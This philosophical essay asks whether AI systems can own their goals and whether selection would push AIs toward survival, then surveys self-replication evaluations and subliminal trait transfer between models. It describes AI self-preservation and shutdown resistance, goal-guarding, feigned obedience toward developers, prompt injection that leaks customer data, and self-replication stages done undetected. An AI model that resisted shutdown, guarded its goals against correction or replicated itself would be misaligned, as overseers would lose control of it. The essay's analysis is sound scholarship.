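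## Whether a built system can have purposes of its own

Suppose a language-model agent books a flight for a user going to a wedding. The agent has a goal by several of the criteria discussed so far. It corrects its mistakes, an observer can predict it well by assuming it wants to book the flight, and it may contain a state that represents the booking. But the user chose the flight, and only the user will miss the wedding if the booking fails. Philosophers disagree about whether a goal like this could ever belong to the agent as well.

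### Machines that serve someone else

Nicholson (2013), in *Organisms*, argues that machines serve ends outside themselves while organisms serve their own. He borrows a comparison between an elephant's heart and the pump in an air conditioner. The heart pumps blood for the good of the elephant, which isn't for anything further, whereas the pump keeps the air conditioner working for the good of its owner. On his view, a machine has a function as a whole, but in an organism only the parts have functions. Farming an animal diverts its activity to extra uses, but the animal still has its own ends.

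Rosenblueth and Wiener argued that if a mechanical dog behaved like a living one, we should attribute the same kind of purpose to both. Nicholson replies that behaviour is evidence of purpose but can't define it, because very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. In the eighteenth century, for example, the engineer Jacques de Vaucanson built a mechanical duck that seemed to eat and digest grain, and physiologists took it seriously in their debates about digestion. After Vaucanson's death, a close examination showed that the grain never reached the tail, and that someone had to load the tail with fake droppings before each show.

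Nicholson thinks the real difference between machines and organisms is what happens when their activity stops. A thermostat that someone switches off is still a thermostat. An organism can't stop all its activity without falling apart, because that activity keeps rebuilding it. This is usually true, but human embryos, for example, can survive for years frozen in clinics with almost no activity. Needing to stay active also isn't enough to give a system a purpose of its own. A hovering drone will crash if its motors stop, but its flight still serves its owner. The motors hold the drone up without making or repairing any part of it, so a better test is whether a system's activity produces the system.

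Applied to AI, Nicholson's argument has four premises:

1. A system has purposes of its own only if its activity serves to keep that system in existence.
2. An organism's activity does this, because its parts produce and repair one another.
3. A machine's activity doesn't, because people build and repair the machine for their own ends.
4. AI systems are machines in this sense.

The argument depends most on the premise that a system must maintain itself to have purposes of its own. The other premises describe how organisms and machines happen to work, and engineers could one day build something that doesn't fit them. Nicholson says that if synthetic biologists built a living cell from scratch, it would act on its own behalf. So even on his view, a built system can have purposes of its own, as long as it then maintains itself.

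### Algorithms and language models

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, extends this line of thought to AI. He grants that algorithms can have purposes and even select among tasks without human help, but says that their goals are "always imposed from outside". On its own, this is a weak reason to deny that the goals are theirs, since the synthetic cell's makers would also have determined what it did at first. Training can also produce goals that nobody imposed, as when the CoinRun agent learned to run to the end of the level.

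Jaeger has a better reason, which is that a cell's parts produce one another, so the cell makes itself. He infers that an organism's basic goal is to keep existing, and that nobody had to give it this goal.

A program can imitate such a circle, for example by rewriting its own rules. Jaeger doubts that this would make it an agent, because computers keep software separate from hardware. A cell's genes specify the enzymes that read those genes, whereas a program doesn't make the computer that runs it. This is a good objection to the claim that a simulated cell keeps itself alive, since the computer would last just as well without the simulation. The objection is less convincing against a robot whose program ran a factory for its own chips and limbs, which would be a physical version of von Neumann's machine.

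Jaeger also concludes that AI of the present kind is extremely unlikely to reach general intelligence. His conclusion rests partly on his definition of general intelligence, which includes the ability to set one's own goals. If we define intelligence by what a system can do, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a system could be extremely capable while serving only someone else's goals.

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) tests language models against three conditions for agency. An agent must produce or at least sustain itself as something distinct from its surroundings (individuality). Its success and failure must depend on what it needs to keep going (normativity). It must also be the source of its interactions with its surroundings (interactional asymmetry). A bacterium swimming toward sugar meets all three conditions. When a nurse turns a patient over in bed, the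 movement is good for the patient, but the patient is not acting, because the nurse is the source of the movement.

They conclude that a language model lacks individuality because people keep it running. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the text passing through the network, the network itself or the hardware underneath. The model lacks normativity because doing badly doesn't put it at risk and because its developers chose the error that training reduced. It partly lacks interactional asymmetry because it acts only in response to a prompt.

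Developers turn language models into agents by adding memory, planning, self-criticism, tools and other agents to work with. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that these additions give the system a larger role in causing what happens, because its output shapes what it does next. But they think the additions don't increase its individuality or normativity.

They point out, as evidence against normativity, that a model often fails to notice a mistake until someone asks about it. This is weak evidence, because an agent that runs a program and reads the error message can find its mistake without being asked. But their argument doesn't depend on it, because a thermostat also detects errors, and its standard of error has nothing to do with keeping the thermostat in existence.

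Barandiaran and Almendros think norms can also arise from a network of habits that sustain one another, so they don't require an agent to have a metabolism. In principle, an AI system could have such habits. But a model whose weights stay fixed doesn't strengthen a habit by repeating it, so its habits would have to form somewhere else, perhaps in its stored memories. They also acknowledge that language models easily count as agents for philosophers who define the mind by how its internal states process information. So the two sides can agree about how a language model works and still disagree about whether it is an agent.

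### A vending machine and a robot

Dennett rejected the idea that organisms have a special kind of purpose that artefacts lack. He began with an American drinks machine that enters a certain state when someone inserts a quarter. If a worthless metal disc puts it into the same state, the machine has made a mistake. He then imagined a new owner in Panama using the machine to sell drinks for quarter-balboas, a local coin that also puts it into that state. Accepting a quarter-balboa is now correct and accepting an American quarter is a mistake, though nothing inside the machine has changed. What the machine is for, and so what counts as an error, depends on how people use it.

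Nicholson could accept all of this, since he thinks machines get their purposes from their users. Dennett meant his next example to show that we are in the same position as machines. Someone wants to sleep in a capsule until the twenty-fifth century. A capsule that stays in one place could run out of power or end up in the path of a new road, so the sleeper builds a robot to carry it. For centuries the robot must find energy and avoid dangers, including other robots that compete with it. The sleeper can't foresee these situations, so the robot has to make its own plans and revise its priorities. It could come to pursue projects the sleeper never had, and might even stop putting the sleeper first.

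If artefacts have only their makers' purposes, then the robot's projects are really the sleeper's. Dennett replied that, by the same reasoning, our own purposes would be merely derived too, because of how we came to exist. Following Dawkins, he described organisms as survival machines for their genes. Our brains exist because they helped our ancestors' genes to spread, but we use them for projects that have nothing to do with spreading genes.

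The comparison isn't exact, because genes, unlike the sleeper, don't want anything. A defender of intrinsic purpose could say that our purposes aren't derived, since there was nobody to derive them from. But it is hard to see why a maker's purpose should prevent the thing made from having its own. Parents might have a daughter because they want an heir for the family business, but if she decides to become a violinist, that ambition is hers.

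Dennett's own subject was meaning. Many philosophers think that a road sign's meaning is derived from people, while thoughts have original meaning, which doesn't come from anything else. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) finds several different claims in his discussion, including that human beings have only derived meaning and that there is no distinction between derived and original meaning. It argues that he establishes neither for thoughts. The corresponding claims about purpose would have different consequences for the robot. If our purposes are derived, we have no reason to think less of the robot's purposes for being derived too. If there is no distinction, calling a goal the robot's own must mean something else, perhaps that the robot can revise it.

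The strongest reply to Dennett is that organisms produce themselves and the robot does not. The violinist's body makes and repairs its own parts, so she has something to lose, but someone else made the robot's parts, and it can't replace them. This reply doesn't depend on where purposes come from. It implies that the violinist would have purposes of her own even if her parents had planned her whole life, and that the robot would still have none if nobody had planned anything for it.

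Dennett's story makes this reply hard to defend. A robot that nobody serviced would probably not last for centuries unless it could repair itself and, eventually, make new parts. The more of its own parts it made, the closer it would come to closure of constraints, and by Nicholson's standard it would then have ends of its own. López-Díaz and Gershenson accept his contrast for conventional artefacts such as hammers and thermostats, but treat it as one piece of evidence among several and don't think it separates every organism from every possible machine.

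### Goals that an agent can read and rewrite

Barandiaran and Almendros compare a bare language model to the main character of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and writes himself notes so that he can still act. The comparison also supports the opposing view, that a built system can have purposes of its own, because the notes record the character's goals and few would doubt that those goals are his.

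The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue that some language agents have beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense. Such an agent keeps written records of its observations and goals, and uses them when it plans. If a desire is any state that guides action in the way desires do, a written goal can be a desire. Leonard Dung treats artificial agency as a profile with several dimensions, including goal-directedness and autonomy. On an account like his, an agent could really have a goal while having very little control over what that goal is.

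The text may describe a character's desire and not the agent's. Suppose a developer writes "wants to be mayor" into the memory of an agent that plays a townsperson in a simulation, and the agent starts to campaign because of this line. If the developer changes the line to "hates politics", the campaign stops, and it is hard to say that anyone has lost anything. But this doesn't show that the agent lacked the goal while it was campaigning, just as a drug that removed a person's ambition wouldn't show that the person had never been ambitious.

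*From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026) tries to explain ownership by the ability to revise goals. It proposes "synthetic teleology", in which a system regularly updates its goal by a rule of this form:

next goal = f(current goal, situation, discrepancy, constraints)

The discrepancy is how far the situation falls short of the goal, and the constraints include safety rules, budgets and company policies. Suppose a user asks an agent to survey research on AI agents in finance. The agent finds very few papers, so the discrepancy is large. Because it has limited time and must stay on topic, it changes its goal to a general survey of AI agents with a section on finance. An ordinary thermostat can switch the heating on or off to reach 20 degrees, but it can't change that target itself.

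Revising a goal in this way seems too easy to be enough for ownership. A programmable thermostat lowers its target every night, but it does so for the householder. The new survey is also still for the user, who may not want it. People set many of the constraints and design the rule f. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* accepts that designers give such a system its starting point, and uses "intrinsic" for a goal that the system regulates internally. This is a useful property to test for, but it is much weaker than what Nicholson means by "intrinsic", because a system could have it without doing anything to maintain itself.

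### Definitions for engineers

Engineers can define an agent without deciding who owns its goals. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, requires an agent to measurably affect its environment, track that environment's state, and pursue objectives over several steps. The objectives may be "externally specified or internally generated". Bent uses "agenticness" instead of "agency" to avoid the latter's philosophical associations.

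Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes an agent as having a goal, a memory, a way to observe and affect its environment, and a way to work out what to do as it goes along. The last requirement excludes a program that only applies corrections its developers wrote in advance. Foster assumes that someone gives the agent its goal and that the agent usually acts with authority from a person or organisation.

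This leaves the practical problem of who may change the goal. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. An agent that is supposed to compare prices might send a customer's details to a stranger. Foster points out that the agent interprets a web page with the same machinery it uses for its user's instructions, so nothing in the agent's structure marks the page as mere information. The attack can succeed whether or not the original goal was the agent's own.

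### Who set it, who can change it and who loses

When people ask whose goal a system is pursuing, they may be asking who set the goal, who can change it, or for whom failure is bad. These questions can have different answers for the same system.

| Goal | Who set it | Who can change it | For whom failure is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees | The householder | The householder | The householder |
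| The CoinRun agent runs to the end of the level | Nobody chose it, but training produced it | The developers, by retraining | Nobody, unless the coin is there |
| A research agent writes a survey | The user | The user and, within limits, the agent | The user |
| A sheepdog gathers sheep | Breeders and a shepherd | The shepherd, by retraining | Mainly the shepherd |
| The same dog looks for food | Nobody | Hardly anyone | The dog |
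| Dennett's robot protects the sleeper | The sleeper | The robot | The sleeper, and perhaps the robot |

A sheepdog pursues goals its trainer gave it, but it also has purposes of its own, such as finding food when it is hungry. So proving that an AI agent got a goal from its user doesn't prove that the agent has no purposes of its own.

To predict what a system will do, we need to know its goal and who or what can change that goal. New instructions may not redirect an agent whose goal is fixed in its weights. If a web page can change the goal, we also need to know what the agent will read. Knowing who set the goal is less useful for prediction, since the CoinRun agent's developers would have been wrong about what it was pursuing, but it matters more for deciding who is responsible for the result.

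Moral standing depends more on whether failure can be bad for the system itself. Losing could harm one chess program and not another that plays the same moves, and we would then have a reason to care about the first for its own sake. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that it may be possible to harm language agents. On one common theory of wellbeing, someone's life goes better when their desires are satisfied, so an agent with desires could be worse off when they are frustrated, even if it doesn't maintain itself. Someone who follows Nicholson would say that only the user loses when the agent fails.

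Self-maintenance doesn't settle whether a system has moral standing either. A bacterium has something to lose, but hardly anyone feels guilty about killing bacteria by boiling water. Many people would say that a being must also be able to feel. If they are right, a robot that rebuilt all its own parts could have purposes of its own and still have no moral claim on us. An agent that could suffer would have such a claim even if its user could rewrite all its goals.

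## Whether selection gives every lasting agent the goal of existing

A built system gets its first goals from its makers or its training, but it may not keep them. If AI systems copied and changed themselves for long enough, natural selection would probably favour some of their goals over others, whatever their makers had intended. Berglas argued in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* that this process would eventually leave existing as the only final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else.

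His main example is an AI that makes paperclips, which writers on AI safety often use to illustrate a powerful system with a pointless goal. The argument has six steps:

1. Things that are good at continuing to exist are the ones that still exist later, especially if they compete for limited resources.
2. An AI that makes paperclips spends resources on them that it could have spent on keeping itself going.
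3. If there are many such AIs, an error will sooner or later produce one that has lost the paperclip goal and only tries to exist.
4. This variant doesn't have to pay for paperclips, so it gradually displaces the others.
5. The same would happen with any other goal that doesn't help an agent to exist.
6. Existing is therefore the only final goal, and every other goal is either a means to it or a flaw that selection will probably remove.

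Berglas compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point. The pencil may stay up for a long time, but once it falls, it won't stand up again by itself.

### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Berglas was attacking the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's final goals are independent of its intelligence. According to *General purpose intelligence*, a defence of the thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom formalised it in "The Superintelligent Will". The *Orthogonality Thesis* entry in Arbital, an online reference work, distinguishes two forms. The basic form is that an agent of any level of intelligence can have any kind of goal. The strong form adds that building such an agent involves no difficulty beyond that of working out how to achieve its goal.

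If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made, we would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them. A mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could presumably reason the same way.

The usual arguments for the orthogonality thesis concern which kinds of mind are possible. They conclude only that logic and physics rule out almost no combination of intelligence and motivation, which *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* describes as a very weak conclusion. Berglas disagrees about which goals would last. His argument doesn't contradict the weak conclusion, because superintelligent paperclip makers have to exist before a variant can displace them.

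### Survival as a means

Berglas rejects the view that an AI would want to survive as a means to some other goal. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, quote the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who wrote in 2008 that "AIs will have a strong drive toward self-preservation" unless people explicitly build them otherwise. A switched-off AI can't make paperclips or play chess, so survival is useful for almost any task. For the same reason, Omohundro and Bostrom expected capable AIs to try to think better, find new ideas, acquire resources and keep their final goals from changing.

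This view raises a problem for Berglas's variant. If a paperclip maker wants to exist only to make paperclips, an error that removes the paperclip goal also removes its reason to exist. The variant would probably sit idle while the others took its hardware. Berglas writes that it would revert to "the intrinsic goal of existing", but this assumes that the AI had such a goal all along, which is what he was trying to prove. He could avoid the problem by supposing that the error replaces the paperclip goal with the goal of existing, which seems possible, though probably rarer than an error that just breaks something.

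### How fast a cheaper goal would spread

Suppose that AIs whose only goal is to exist grow in number by 10 per cent each period. Paperclip makers grow by 9 per cent, because they use some of their resources for paperclips. The variant starts as one AI in a million. Each period multiplies the ratio of variants to paperclip makers by 1.10 ÷ 1.09, so the time until the two are equally common is:

ln(1,000,000) ÷ ln(1.10 ÷ 1.09) = 13.816 ÷ 0.00913, or about 1,513 periods

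The variant would reach 1 per cent of the population after about 1,010 periods and 99 per cent after about 2,016. Parity would take fifteen centuries if a period is a year, or nine weeks if it is an hour. A small but lasting advantage is therefore enough for the variant to dominate, which supports Berglas's argument. But the time required depends heavily on the size of the advantage. If the paperclip makers grew by 9.9 per cent, parity would take about 15,200 periods.

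No population could keep growing this fast for so long. After 1,513 periods, each of the original paperclip makers would have more than 10⁵⁶ descendants, but the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. If there were room for the population to grow a millionfold, the paperclip makers would fill it in about 160 periods, when the variants would still be only about four in a million. From then on, the variants could spread only by taking over hardware from rivals that outnumbered them by more than 200,000 to one.

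The calculation makes four main assumptions:

- The AIs go on being copied, period after period.
- Copies inherit their goals, apart from occasional changes.
- Making paperclips always costs the same share of growth.
- No established AI suppresses the variant while it is rare.

The effect of making paperclips on the AI's survival is unlikely to stay constant. While people control the AI, they keep it running because it makes paperclips, and a variant that stopped making them would be the first to be switched off. Berglas accepts this and expects the paperclip goal to disappear only after people have lost control.

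Even then, a patient paperclip maker could avoid losing growth by making its paperclips later. Resources it invests in growth increase by 10 per cent a period, so for every paperclip it gives up now, it can make 1.1 in the next period. It will prefer to wait if it values a paperclip next period at more than 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 91 per cent, of one today. One of Berglas's readers similarly argued that a paperclip maker would lose to rivals that were more willing to delay gratification. Selection would then favour patience, and a sufficiently patient AI could keep its paperclip goal and still grow as fast as the variant.

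### Generations, luck and guarded goals

Some readers of the original essay also questioned whether selection would have time to work. They argued that the first advanced AI people build might do almost anything, because no AIs have yet competed to survive. An AI that had spread across the universe would be more likely to show the effects of competition. Others replied that the number of generations matters more than the number of years, and that an AI could test many variations of itself in simulation and release the best ones.

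Berglas granted that a lone AI would have no rivals and so would not be subject to natural selection, but thought this situation unstable because the AI's components would compete with one another. If the AI acquired a better program for proving theorems, for example, the old one would fall out of use. This is a kind of selection, but the new program replaces the old one because it does what the AI needs better, so the competition doesn't give the AI as a whole a reason to abandon its goal of making paperclips.

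Chance also shapes lineages, because a gene can spread or disappear through luck, which biologists call genetic drift. By a standard result in population genetics, a single new variant with an advantage of 0.9 per cent has only about a 2 per cent chance of escaping extinction in a population of constant size. If the same error happened often enough, one of the resulting variants would eventually spread.

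But errors would also produce AIs with new goals that slowed their growth. Suppose one copy in a thousand acquired such a goal, which reduced its growth by 0.9 per cent. Errors and selection would balance when about 11 per cent of the population (0.001 ÷ 0.009) had such goals. At that point, existing would be the most common final goal but not the only one.

Another objection was that people can design an AI to do a task and then shut down. Berglas would presumably answer that such an AI won't be around for long. But a line of these AIs could last if people kept making more of them, even though each one was trying to finish and stop. People have kept making fireworks for centuries, for example, because a firework destroys itself when it works properly.

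The strongest objection is that an AI could guard its goals. A paperclip-making AI that understood Berglas's argument would have a reason to check its copies for errors and destroy rivals while they were weak, because it would then make more paperclips in the long run. It would also have a large advantage over any variant that appeared after it had taken over most of the available hardware.

Defenders of Berglas replied that guarding a goal takes resources and may not work. Computers can copy a file exactly, but an AI that wants to become more intelligent has to change itself. It would have to predict what a more intelligent successor would want, and might get this wrong. Another participant answered that the AI's goals would then keep changing until it happened on one it could guard. Berglas thought they would change until the AI had the goal of existing, which selection would preserve.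 This is plausible if many AIs are competing, but an AI that has already eliminated its rivals could settle on a different goal.

### Turning its own hardware into paperclips

A case from the same discussion separates Berglas's view from the view that survival is a means. In it, a paperclip maker has turned everything it can reach into paperclips, except its own hardware. It should now convert its hardware too if it wanted to exist only to make paperclips, but stop if existing is its final goal.

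The paperclip maker might have reason to delay turning its own hardware into paperclips. Suppose a paperclip weighs a gram and the hardware weighs 1,000 tonnes, enough for a billion paperclips. If the AI thinks it has a 1 per cent chance of finding another million tonnes of metal, it can expect to make 0.01 × 10¹², or 10 billion, more paperclips by continuing to exist. It will preserve itself until that expected gain falls below a billion. Until then, it would behave much like an AI whose only goal was to exist.

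Berglas could reply, correctly, that only the AIs that keep their hardware will remain. But an AI could last for a very long time, and outlast all its rivals, without ever having existence as its final goal.

A similar test, which doesn't require waiting until the metal runs out, is to offer to replace the AI with a better paperclip maker. If it trusted the offer, an AI that valued survival only as a means to making paperclips should accept, while one that valued survival for its own sake should refuse. The result would be harder to interpret if the AI regarded its replacement as a later version of itself. Berglas thought an AI would want its lineage of code to continue, but he wasn't sure what "itself" would mean in this case.

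One of his readers argued more broadly that knowing an AI is trying to exist helps us very little in predicting what it will do, because very different actions could count as trying to exist. A person may see survival as raising children, as earning eternal life through celibacy or as storing food and guns in a bunker.

### Lasting populations and what their members want

The writer Jamie Freestone reached much the same conclusion as Berglas, that living things and AIs have self-perpetuation as their final goal. He argues that an agent has to last long enough to do anything else, and that things that are better at perpetuating themselves tend to do so. Freestone admits that the second claim is a tautology. The first is also true, but it only shows that lasting is a precondition for pursuing a goal, as breathing is for singing, and not that it is the goal itself.

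Freestone also imagines an AI that destroys humanity while pursuing some doomed project, then shuts down because nobody is left to run the power stations. If that could happen, an AI can be very good, for a while, at pursuing something other than its own existence.

The same gap appears in Berglas's last step, which goes from what happens to a population to what each member wants. Most restaurants that have been open for fifty years must have covered their costs, but this doesn't tell us what their owners care about. One owner may care about money and another only about cooking, and both restaurants will stay open if enough people pay for the food. If rents rise, the owners who care only about cooking may close first. A larger share of the remaining owners would then care about money, even though none of them had changed their mind.

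Over time, selection could make traits that help AIs last more common in a population of AIs. Wanting to exist could be one of those traits, but so could being useful to people, being hard to remove from a computer, or guarding a goal such as making paperclips.

### Selfish behaviour without selfish goals

Hendrycks (2023) gives a more careful version of the argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. He writes that AIs "need not intend to maximize their fitness", just as a liver fluke in an infected ant does not intend to maximize its own.

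Hendrycks thinks AIs will easily meet the usual three conditions for natural selection, which he takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. He expects companies to adapt AIs to different tasks, build new versions from old ones and copy whatever succeeds. New versions can resemble old ones even without reproduction, because developers can reuse the same data and training methods when they train a model from scratch.

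In one of Hendrycks's examples, one AI is easy to turn off and another is so closely tied to a company's daily operations that removing it would be inconvenient. The second is more likely to survive and spread. In another example, a company tells its AI not to get caught breaking the law, while a competitor tells its AI not to break the law at all. Hendrycks expects the first company's AI to do better because it has more options.

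Hendrycks supports his claim that selection isn't limited to biology by citing the Price equation, which doesn't mention genes. It gives the change in the average value of a trait, z:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄ + E(w × Δz) ÷ w̄

Here w is an individual's number of successors, and w̄ is the average number. Cov(w, z) measures whether individuals with more of the trait have more successors. Δz is the average difference in the trait between an individual's successors and the individual itself, and E means the average over the population.

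Suppose that half of a company's AI agents are hard to switch off (z = 1) and half are easy (z = 0). The first kind average 1.2 successors and the second kind 0.8, so w̄ is 1. Cov(w, z) is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5, or 0.1. If the successors are exactly like their predecessors, the share that is hard to switch off rises from 50 to 60 per cent. But if developers retrain one in six of the first kind's successors, making them easy to switch off, the second term is 0.5 × 1.2 × (−1/6), or −0.1, and the share stays at 50 per cent.

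Selection favors agents that are hard to switch off, whether they resist or their users have come to depend on them, so the selection argument can't show that AIs will want to survive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, even counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build AIs that are more intelligent but harder to understand, because this reduces human control. People could reasonably worry about such an AI, but it might have no goal beyond doing the work they gave it.

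### Wolves and spaniels

The Price equation also gives the same result whether developers, customers or chance decided which AIs to copy. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks goes wrong here, because he uses a definition of natural selection that includes selective breeding, then draws conclusions justified only for blind selection, in which no intelligent agent chooses what survives. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too, and breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing.

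Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. They note that GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Breeders' tastes already explain why cocker spaniels have floppy ears. Saying that the spaniel's genes manipulate people into copying them by making the dog look sweet adds little to that explanation, and Boudry and Friederich think that talk of selfish AIs would add just as little.

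Boudry and Friederich emphasise that domesticated AIs could still be dangerous, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army might breed AIs to fight too. They also consider whether market competition could produce selfish AIs that nobody wanted. Competition hasn't had that kind of effect on air travel, which has become much safer because passengers and regulators cared about safety. They grant that AI is harder to regulate because it has many uses and its inner workings are obscure. But plant breeders chose which plants to grow without understanding genes.

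Plant breeding is a less reassuring example than it seems, because breeders also get whatever goes along with the traits they choose. Boudry and Friederich mention that some potato varieties turned out to be poisonous, which nobody had wanted. Similarly, if users keep the assistants that flatter them, flattery will spread even though no developer intended it. This doesn't show that assistants would come to want to survive, but it does show that foresight in each choice doesn't guarantee control over the result.

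Another worry is that an AI that already cared about its survival could see what its developers were selecting for and pretend to be obedient. Boudry and Friederich answer that this assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. Their answer works against Hendrycks but not against Omohundro, whose argument they deliberately set aside. He holds that an AI could value survival as a means to other goals without any history of selection. Yet in *The Selfish Machine*, a popular version of the article, Boudry (2025) says the "one crucial detail" in deciding whether to fear a superintelligent computer is whether it evolved by natural selection. This would be true only if Omohundro's argument failed.

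Like Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich would expect AIs to seek dominance and resist being switched off if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing for computing power without human supervision for many generations. They add that intelligent AIs might instead plan their own development, in which case selection still wouldn't be blind. Such AIs would presumably choose successors that served their existing goals, just as the paperclip maker guards its goal.

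### Intelligence instead of existence

In April 2026, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* made a similar argument for a different final goal. The essay accepts that a highly intelligent paperclip maker is possible, but predicts that when AIs improve themselves and compete, those that value intelligence for its own sake will tend to win. It draws on the philosopher Nick Land, who held that selection leads agents to pursue self-preservation, resources and similar aims for their own sake, not just as means to other ends.

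Its main new argument is that keeping a simple goal takes work. "Paperclip" is a rough human category, and an AI whose understanding of physics kept changing would have to keep working out what counted as one. An AI that directly valued greater intelligence and power could avoid some of that work. The essay acknowledges that a paperclip maker can do science and acquire computers in order to make paperclips, but argues that this goal would be unlikely to survive repeated changes in how the AI understands the world.

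This supports Berglas's argument by identifying a disadvantage that patience wouldn't remove, but it is unclear how large the disadvantage would be. Deciding what counts as a paperclip seems easy compared with conquering the solar system. An AI that valued intelligence would also have to decide what counted as more of it, because "intelligence" is a rough category too.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* also argues that it is contradictory to imagine an AI that could conquer the world but never notice that its goal was an accident of training. But the AI could notice and not care, just as people can learn that evolution explains their love for their children without loving them any less. Some critics added that defenders of orthogonality had never claimed that competition would produce every goal equally often. They had claimed only that someone who understood intelligence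 well enough could build a mind with any goal.

The essay treats an AI that wins early and locks in its goal as the strongest objection. It replies that even an AI without rivals would need intelligence to repair itself, anticipate new threats and control its own descendants. But this shows only that the AI would need intelligence as a means to its goal. The essay says its view would lose support if capable models kept their literal training goals as their understanding changed, or if, in complex environments, agents with narrow goals often beat agents that pursued intelligence.

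One commenter on *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* doubted that selection favours intelligence, since ants are very successful without much of it. If small programs could copy themselves using few resources and take useful mechanisms from one another, huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might outcompete a few highly intelligent ones. The author replied that ants aren't competing with us to rule the world, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. That may be a good reason to expect intelligent agents to hold most of the power, but selection could still fill most of the world's computers with simple agents.

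## How far present AI systems maintain themselves and produce successors

Small programs have copied themselves for decades. In the early 1990s, the ecologist Thomas Ray put a hand-written self-copying program of 80 instructions into Tierra, a simulated computer. Shorter programs soon evolved that copied themselves using their neighbours' copying instructions, much as a virus uses a cell's machinery.

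*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas et al., 2024) describes a simulation in which self-copying programs arose from random code. The simulation began with a pool of about 131,000 strings of 64 random bytes. It repeatedly picked two strings, joined them, ran the result as a program and split it again. Most bytes did nothing, but a few were instructions, including some that copied a byte from one place to another. In about 40 per cent of runs, strings that copied themselves over their partners appeared within 16,000 rounds and took over the pool. This happened even without random mutations, because the strings rewrote themselves and one another.

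The result depends on the programming language, since no replicators arose in a language with only one kind of instruction. In *What Is Life?* (2025), Agüera y Arcas attributes the takeovers to mergers, in which fragments that each copy a little join into programs that copy everything.

The winning strings are active replicators in Dawkins's sense, and nobody chose what would succeed. Heredity and selection can therefore begin among programs that have no goals. But the researchers built the pool and ran every string, and a 64-byte string is easy to copy. A language model consists of billions of numbers and needs powerful hardware, so copying itself to another computer is a long task that it can fail.

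### Copying a language model

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the skills a model would need to copy itself. Its benchmark, RepliBench, covers obtaining model weights and computing power, starting a copy and keeping it running. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

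The models did best at simplified versions of the early stages, such as getting money and computing power. They struggled to start copies and keep them running. AISI judged them unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete all the stages in order undetected. If an AI succeeded at each of four stages 60 per cent of the time, and the results were independent, it would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time (0.6⁴).

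RepliBench tests the skills separately, in a closed environment with simulated banks and cloud providers where possible. AISI therefore treats failure as more informative than success. A model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate, but one that can might still fail to combine the skills.

In May 2026, the American safety group Palisade Research tested the whole sequence on computers that it had deliberately made vulnerable. Antena 3's *Autoreplicarea inteligenței artificiale nu mai e SF* reports that two versions of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, made working copies of themselves, the smaller in 33 per cent of attempts and the larger in 19 per cent. In one run, the smaller version spread across computers in four countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single instruction, and the researchers then stopped it.

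Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of its attempts to install Qwen, a different model, which it was copying because Claude's own weights aren't public. Its role was roughly that of a cell copying a virus. The figure therefore measures how well Claude can copy a model, not how often Claude reproduces.

The security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He thought even moderate monitoring would make the results much less alarming, since a company would probably notice 100 gigabytes crossing its network every time a model copied itself. This is a good objection for large models, but it is weaker for small ones because they need to move less data.

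KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* reports that Anthropic studied small models in October 2026. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do the many steps needed to spread across poorly secured household devices, but they struggled to complete the whole sequence. An open model called GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed a simplified test that left out some of the security steps. Anthropic predicted that small models would manage the full sequence by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate, and it expected such systems to spread slowly.

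These experiments measure what models can do when researchers set up the task, not what they tend to do. AISI found limited evidence of models replicating outside controlled environments. Exact copies of a model's weights, like genetically identical cuttings from an apple tree, would also have no inherited differences for selection to act on.

### A liking for owls

Companies often train one model on text that another has produced, which could pass on traits less exactly. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that this can happen even when the text seems unrelated to the trait. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number sequence and trained a "student" on the rest. The student had started as the same model as the teacher, but without the instruction about owls. After training, it named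 the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent.

Students trained on numbers from a teacher with no special liking for owls didn't change in this way. This comparison makes the result evidence of heredity, because the students resembled their own teachers more than they resembled students in general. The researchers also passed on a tendency to give harmful answers by training students on numbers from a teacher they had trained to write insecure code.

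The effect usually disappeared when the teacher and student were built from different base models, the models that existed before this extra training. It also disappeared when the researchers put the numbers in the student's prompt instead of training it on them. The numbers therefore don't contain a message about owls that any model could decode.

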